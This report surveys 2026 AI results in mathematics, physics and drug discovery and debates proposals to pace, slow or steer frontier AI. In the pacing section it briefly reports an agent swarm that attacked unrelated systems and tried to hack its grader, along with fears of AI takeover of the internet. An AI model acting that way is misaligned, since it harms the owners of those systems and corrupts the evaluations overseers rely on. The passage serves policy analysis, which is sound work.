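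A more famous result followed in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The proof showed that a solution of these equations can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 autonomous agents, Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, Quanta's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each.

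These successes come from a larger set of attempts. In May, a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, a then-unreleased model. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems "without success".

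### General models in physics

In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems supplied by world experts. A typical problem would take such an expert about a day or less without AI. In one problem, about a fluid flowing over a flat plate, the agent had to simulate the flow in three dimensions, extract the velocities at a given height and work out the size of the main disturbances there.

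The agents worked without human hints but could search the web and write their own programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 problems, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right. The researchers ran the full test only once per agent, so a gap of three problems may not mean much. They had initially marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

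The breadth of this performance matters as much as the score, because no specialised system could work across so many fields. The problems ranged from biological physics to cosmology, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Without web search, Astra and Opus still solved 46 each, which suggests that these models have memorised much of the research literature.

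But the test covered only one part of research. Chandra and colleagues describe the questions as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist extends a known result by known methods. They report that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Before an agent has anything to solve, a physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at switching to a more manageable problem when the first is too hard, and tend to suggest new problems full of details that people find uninteresting. The researchers could not measure these weaknesses, but their impression matches Hassabis's view that asking the right question is the hardest part.

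### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because people or computers can check an answer without doing anything in the physical world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code.

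Alpöge had used Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The organisation behind Lean and another mathematical body endorsed the result the next day. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof, and that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the proof was correct before any of them understood it.

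Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a model proposed 353 drugs and 9 of them worked, the same success rate DeepMind's agent had on the Erdős problems. Ruling out hundreds of failed proofs with Lean takes only some computing time. To find the 9 good drugs, researchers would have to make the candidates and test them on cells, then animals, then people. Some of the candidates might harm the volunteers who took them.

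Quick checking also lets a model try again. Liam Price, an amateur who has used chatbots to solve Erdős problems, asks one copy of a chatbot for a proof, has a fresh copy criticise it, and repeats this until the proof looks workable. He can go through many rounds in the time a biologist spends waiting for cells to grow. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that general models can reason at the frontier of a science, but weak evidence of how much they would speed up a science that depends on experiments.

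### How much generality the benefits need

This case is consistent with using specialised systems for the problems that suit them. Amodei calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", but also considers it perhaps the most powerful existing example of AI transforming biology. A specialised system may be enough for a problem that has Hassabis's three features. The argument for general AI is strongest for the work around these problems, such as noticing that two fields are connected or deciding what to try after an experiment fails.

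It is also unclear how much more capable general models would have to become to deliver the largest benefits. If frontier development had stopped at the end of 2026, scientists would still have had models that could do a day's expert calculation for a few dollars. They would not have had the virtual biologist that Amodei forecasts, because it would have to run a whole research project, and Chandra and colleagues find that agents still need people to set their direction. A freeze would preserve much of what general AI has been shown to do, but give up benefits that may be much larger and are much less certain.

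A freeze on general AI might also delay some of the specialised tools that supporters of the freeze want to keep. Amodei's list of discoveries that powerful AI could make begins with better specialised tools like AlphaFold, though researchers built AlphaFold itself without general AI.

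## The case for slowing or steering AI without a ban

Many people worry about the race for general capability but don't want governments to ban what it might produce. Some favour *pacing*, which means letting general models keep improving, but more slowly. Others wouldn't slow the race, but would put money and effort into technologies that protect people or into making good use of existing AI.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

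In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build more capable models, which then do the same. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that AI systems could advance faster than developers' ability to understand and control them. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had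 nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study *alignment*, or how to get AI to pursue what its developers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in more instructive ways. He believes that an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

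Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers couldn't have used the time in 2023, but lawmakers could have. He himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Lastly, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

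Three of Amodei's main rivals endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, as a dissenter.

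Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Otherwise, the endorsements committed the rivals to very little, because the rivals had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

### What pacing leaves alone

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Under this definition, pacing restricts future frontier models and leaves today's in use. A hospital could keep its diagnostic assistant, and a mathematician could keep asking a chatbot for proofs. AlphaFold's successors would also be unaffected, as long as they stayed far below the frontier in general capability.

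A pacing law therefore doesn't need to define a beneficial use, because it would apply whatever a company's purpose. If a government instead banned frontier AI except for medicine, officials would have to decide whether a company training an enormous general model "for drug discovery" qualified. Under pacing, officials would still have to decide which models count as frontier models and which research helps to build the next one, and companies would surely argue about both. But evaluators inside the companies could investigate these questions, because the answers depend on what a model can do and what a laboratory is doing with it.

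Many supporters want this combination of continued benefits and slower frontier progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the back. Eth says almost everyone who signed the July statement wants "better chatbots and doctors and science", but not superintelligence in 2027.

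If Amodei is right that powerful general AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years, even slowing its arrival would delay cures. The issue is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself has survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at high risk of cancer, also argued for slower progress in a June 2026 essay for The Atlantic. People who oppose a slowdown often appeal to the interests of patients, and Pierson has as much reason as most to want new treatments quickly. Her essay is a counterexample to the assumption that people who need medical progress must want AI to advance as fast as possible. She can't speak for everyone with a dangerous illness, though, and someone who is already dying may well choose differently.

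### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment:** companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
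2. **Testing:** government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors.
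5. **Pacing:** the law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. As he describes it, the wait would apply only to research on making AI more capable. A company could in principle give a new model to cancer researchers on the first day while its own AI researchers were still waiting. The rule would restrict only one dangerous use, and defining that use is much easier than listing all the good ones.

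In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland (2026) objects to Amodei's preferred method of blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. It doubts the threshold method because the science of risk assessment is immature and officials would have to make contested judgements about each model. Lifland nevertheless wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

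Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last claim. This is also his main disagreement with Aguirre, who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a full AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small.

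In December, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). So he most firmly opposes a pause by the United States alone.

### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of these principles. It delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) adds that this wait could grow over time.

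*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial", given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commenter RogerDearnaley points to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

However, the effect on the frontier may be tiny. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so most of the work that leads to more capable AI continued.

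A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). Lifland reports results for two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
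|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
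| 60–90-day wait for each model | Automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because a late model is also late in helping to build the next one. But it is less than the sum of the waits. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock found. They explain that researchers would keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

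These figures are rough. They all depend on the same model of how AI progress speeds up, so Lifland's results and Gould and Bostock's don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his figures for the waiting period are medians with a wide range. Counting days also leaves out part of what Anthropic wanted from its delay, since six weeks of better security could prevent a theft even if they barely changed any dates.

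Still, Amodei's proposals gain much less time than he wants. He hopes for a year or two, but even the 60-day wait gains about four months.

### A much longer slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios covered in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would build more capable systems gradually instead of racing in secret. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their work except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the plan with five others, told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it poses.

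Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

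This plan is nominally about pacing, but for the next few years it would look rather like Aguirre's. Both would delay superintelligence until people could control it. The main difference is that the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive and has a date in mind, so general models would keep improving.

Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had assumed Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but after reading the November essay he revised this to 85. His own advice is to stop the car. Whether he is right depends on how close developers are to catastrophe, and on whether they could learn anything useful by continuing slowly. Amodei thinks they could, because they need capable models to study.

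### Rivals that do not slow

The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would carry on. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Amodei accepts much of this. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead their Chinese rivals, because otherwise projects that didn't slow would pull ahead. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. So the United States acting alone might not manage even the shorter end of the "year or two" he hopes for, let alone a delay until 2040.

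The objection is weaker against Amodei's actual proposals. A 60-to-90-day wait would cause an estimated delay of about two to five months, which would use up much of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. He also wants to lengthen the lead by stopping China from buying advanced chips or renting them remotely, protecting American models from theft, and cracking down on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese companies rely on distillation, slower progress in America might also slow them a little.

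Anything longer would require an agreement between the two governments. Amodei describes several possible agreements, from most to least feasible. The governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The least feasible option is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that each country would give up relatively little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

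The comparison is helpful but optimistic, because inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Governments would have to solve this verification problem before either side could trust a limit on the speed of AI development. The July statement's request for tools therefore seems sensible, even if China is unlikely to sign anything soon.

### Who sets the pace

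Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, thinks companies shouldn't set their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earned similar salaries, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

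The November essay answers part of this. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that failed to regulate itself could endanger the public. Under his proposed law, evaluation would be compulsory, and the government would license outside evaluators and could block models. Companies would remain liable for harm even when they had complied, and states could pass stricter rules in most areas. But licensed evaluators can still hope for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Lawmakers who took Karpf's worry seriously would have to decide who pays the evaluators and how soon they may join the industry.

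Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back better products, their customers may get less for their money than they would under competition. Four consumers made roughly this complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

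The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao consider the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

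Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on AI safety. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives its contributors, as one possible answer, the similar position that no exemption is needed because existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

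The law is an obstacle to a private agreement about speed, but a much smaller one to the rest of Amodei's plan. A company can delay its own model without asking anyone. If Congress imposed a waiting period on every frontier company, they would all slow down without an agreement among themselves. That is a good reason to prefer legislation to a pact, apart from Karpf's doubts about trusting the companies.

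### Steering towards protective technology

Steering rests on the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this *differential technological development*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. He suspects that, as long as research continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. If so, blocking a dangerous technology forever is unlikely to work, but developing a defence against it first might. For example, the world is much safer if the ability to make a vaccine in days arrives before amateurs can design viruses than if it arrives afterwards.

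Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend people against it, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk, such as wind and solar power in place of coal.

Specialised AI could substitute for general AI in the same way. If protein models and better laboratories produced enough new medicines, a health ministry would have less reason to want a more capable general model. The ministry could fund this work through a public research programme without banning anything.

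But the comparison with energy is imperfect. A solar farm can take a coal plant's customers because both sell the same electricity, while a protein model can take very few customers from a company whose general model writes software, answers emails and may one day replace office workers. Specialised tools might therefore supply the medicines and still do little to weaken the commercial reasons for the race.

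Funders would also have to predict which technologies reduce risk. Sandbrink and colleagues think this is sometimes possible, and in many cases it seems easy. Better air filters make pandemics less likely and are hard to use as weapons. Protein design is harder to classify, because the same software might help make a vaccine or a toxin.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as clean indoor air, fast vaccine production and software that engineers can prove secure. He likes defence partly because nobody has to decide who the good people are, as when an air filter protects everyone in a room. He also wants defences that don't depend on a central authority, because he fears that a government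 or company with exclusive control of powerful AI could abuse it.

Buterin, a technology enthusiast who first argued for steering AI towards defence, later proposed a way to slow it as well. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Large AI chips would need authorisation every week from several international bodies and would stop working without it. He saw this as a last resort that could allow more time to prepare.

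### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see less need to slow AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products, and from the even slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with change especially slow in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

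On this view, governments that want the benefits of AI should concentrate on adoption. They could train workers, release useful data and help hospitals test AI tools properly. These measures would help with both specialised and general systems, and a country could start on them without waiting for a new model.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to rules about who may build powerful models. They doubt that such rules can last as the cost of building a model falls, and they worry that concentrating AI in a few companies creates weak points. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and security training are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model the criminal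 used.

This argument is convincing about fraud, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute its broader point. A proof of a famous conjecture is progress in methods, and hospitals can still take years to change. But the comparison with electric motors is much less reassuring about recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training it, without rebuilding a factory or persuading a regulator. The swarm in Amodei's example also didn't need slow, society-wide adoption before it attacked systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

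The usual objection to steering is that it doesn't slow the race. A government could fund vaccines, secure software and better weather models, and the frontier companies would still train their next models on the same schedule. Supporters can reply that steering is practical because it doesn't require slowing the race. A country that installs air filters is safer whether or not China does the same, rival companies don't have to agree on anything, and no patient has to wait longer for a treatment. Governments therefore have little excuse not to do it.

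How well defences protect people depends on when they are ready. Replacing insecure software or refitting the ventilation in a country's schools takes years. If Amodei is right that agents could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, many of the defences would arrive too late unless someone also slowed frontier AI development.

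## Medicine: what specialised systems and general models have each achieved

Specialised medical AI is worth paying for only if it can lead to new medicines. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. AI has made much more difference to some parts of that work than to others.

### From a disease to a drug

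Drug researchers usually begin by choosing a *target*, most often a protein that helps cause the disease. If they choose the wrong one, a drug can act on it as intended and patients still won't get better. Specialised systems look for targets in data about genes and diseased tissue. Language models can also suggest targets by connecting findings from papers that few people would read together.

Chemists then need a molecule that changes what the target does. They may screen a huge library of compounds or design something new. The first molecule they find usually binds weakly, so they spend months or years adjusting it until it binds tightly, lasts long enough in the body and does not affect other proteins. Most specialised AI for drug discovery works at this stage. It predicts the shapes of proteins, proposes molecules and estimates which are likely to be toxic.

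Before giving the drug to people, researchers test it on cells and animals. Software can already rule out some bad candidates. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to replace some animal testing, partly with computer models of toxicity. But software predictions that a molecule is safe cannot yet replace laboratory tests entirely.

Human trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or another treatment in 300 to 3,000. General models can help with the paperwork. For example, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare patients' records with trials' entry rules. This cut screening time by about 43%, but it did not shorten the time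 needed to treat patients and observe the effects.

### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that is much harder to measure. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes how a student could spend much of their twenties trying to photograph a handful of proteins.

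AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. Jumper and colleagues explain the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021):

1. AlphaFold searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so paired changes are a clue that the two are close.
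3. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises the table many times. The calculation encourages the entries to agree with each other. For example, if A is next to B and B is next to C, then A can't be very far from C.
4. It converts the table into coordinates, treating each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn. It then runs the result back through the network several times to improve it.
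5. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so users know which parts of the structure to trust.

In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold predicted the positions of protein backbones with a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

Hassabis and Manyika recount that the team then predicted structures for about 200 million proteins over a year and put them in a free database. AlphaFold needed no general model for this. Transformer argues that it worked so well because protein structure was one of biology's most tractable problems. The problem offered the data and clear objective that Hassabis looks for, and researchers could check the predictions against experiments.

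The predictions also vary in confidence. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) reported confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in the first release for human proteins. Many of the others belong to flexible stretches with no single shape to predict.

### What a chemist still has to find out

AlphaFold 2 predicts a single static structure for a protein, but chemists also need to know how a drug molecule will bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of the protein and the drug molecule together. It starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually adjusts them into a plausible arrangement, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. On a standard set of test cases, Abramson and colleagues (2024) found that it placed the drug molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position about 76% of the time. Vina, a widely used conventional program, did so 52% of the time, even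 though it was given the protein's real structure.

Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts both where a molecule binds and how tightly. Tightness matters because a drug that binds weakly may need an impractically large dose. The developers report that Boltz-2 comes close to the accuracy of detailed physics simulations while running at least 1,000 times faster. Other specialised systems design the drug itself. Chai Discovery (2025) used its Chai-2 model to design antibodies for 52 targets, testing no more than 20 designs for each. For half of the targets, at least one of these designs bound to the target.

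AlphaFold 3 and similar models can still get basic chemistry wrong. Masters and colleagues (2025, Nature Communications) altered proteins on the computer to remove the features that hold a molecule in its usual binding site. The models often placed the molecule there anyway. They may have been partly reproducing familiar complexes instead of modelling the forces involved. This weakness matters most for entirely new kinds of drugs, where chemists would most like help.

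Even a perfect protein structure would leave out most of what decides whether a drug works. It doesn't show whether the drug will reach the right organ or damage the liver, or whether blocking the protein will help the patient. Transformer points out that sickle cell anaemia comes from a single faulty molecule, but that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases involving many kinds of cell. Knowing the shape of every protein in a tumour would not necessarily explain why it spreads.

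### Drugs that computers helped to find

The best way to judge these tools is by how the drugs affect people, but it isn't always obvious which drugs to count. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, notes that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". AI may have chosen the target, designed the molecule or only helped to rank candidates that chemists already had.

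Rentosertib is one of the drugs that best fit the label. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. The company calls this generative AI, but the software was built for biology and chemistry and was not a chatbot.

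In the phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The main aim was to test safety, and side effects were about as common on the highest dose as at the middle one, at 83% of patients, compared with 71% on the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out:

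| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

This result is promising, since patients with the disease normally get worse. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the two intervals overlap a good deal. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial will compare it with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with the main results expected in October 2029.

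Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has better evidence but a weaker claim to be an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it. Nimbus combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes how the partners designed the molecule to fit its target, an enzyme called TYK2, as closely as possible. Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 could treat psoriasis, so Nimbus used computers to improve a molecule, not to find a new cause of the disease. Nimbus's head of research told PharmaVoice that he wouldn't describe zasocitinib as the first approved AI drug.

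Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, seems to work. Takeda ran two large phase 3 trials. *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill on Phase III trial* (Beaney, 2025) describes them as randomised and double-blind, with both a placebo and an existing drug for comparison. One of them enrolled 1,108 people (RTTNews, *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis Achieves Primary*). After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on the placebo.

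A later trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a rival pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. She attributes the difference partly to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2. If she is right, careful molecular design made a large difference to patients even though an existing drug already had the same target.

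Takeda says that 62.1% of patients taking the drug in its two earlier trials had an adverse event by week 16, compared with 46.9% of those on placebo. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on the drug and less than 1% of those on placebo. The company says it found no new safety concerns. The FDA is due to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

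### The first approval

As of November 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. China's regulator has given conditional approval to one that qualifies, at least under a generous definition: mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. People's Daily's *China aprueba la comercialización del primer fármaco innovador asistido por IA* (2026) reported the approval in September.

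Westlake University and its partners began with a *DNA-encoded library* of 49 billion compounds, each carrying a strand of DNA that works like a barcode. Researchers can mix the whole library with a target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick and read the barcodes of what is left. The target was an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself and that the drug Paxlovid already blocked.

This left more than 100 promising compounds. Making and testing them all would have been slow, so the team built an AI model for this one enzyme and used it to choose nine. Six of the nine strongly blocked the enzyme, according to *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (Liu, 2026), an interview with the developers. The team then spent two years improving the best compound. They retrained the model on each round of laboratory results and used its predictions to plan the next round. The process from discovery to the end of clinical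 trials took three and a half years.

Six out of nine is less impressive than it sounds because the library already excluded nearly all of the bad candidates. The others weren't tested, so nobody knows how many of them would also have worked. Huang Jing, a biologist on the team, told Liu that AI had cut costs significantly but had not yet transformed drug development as a whole, because developers usually apply it to one early step.

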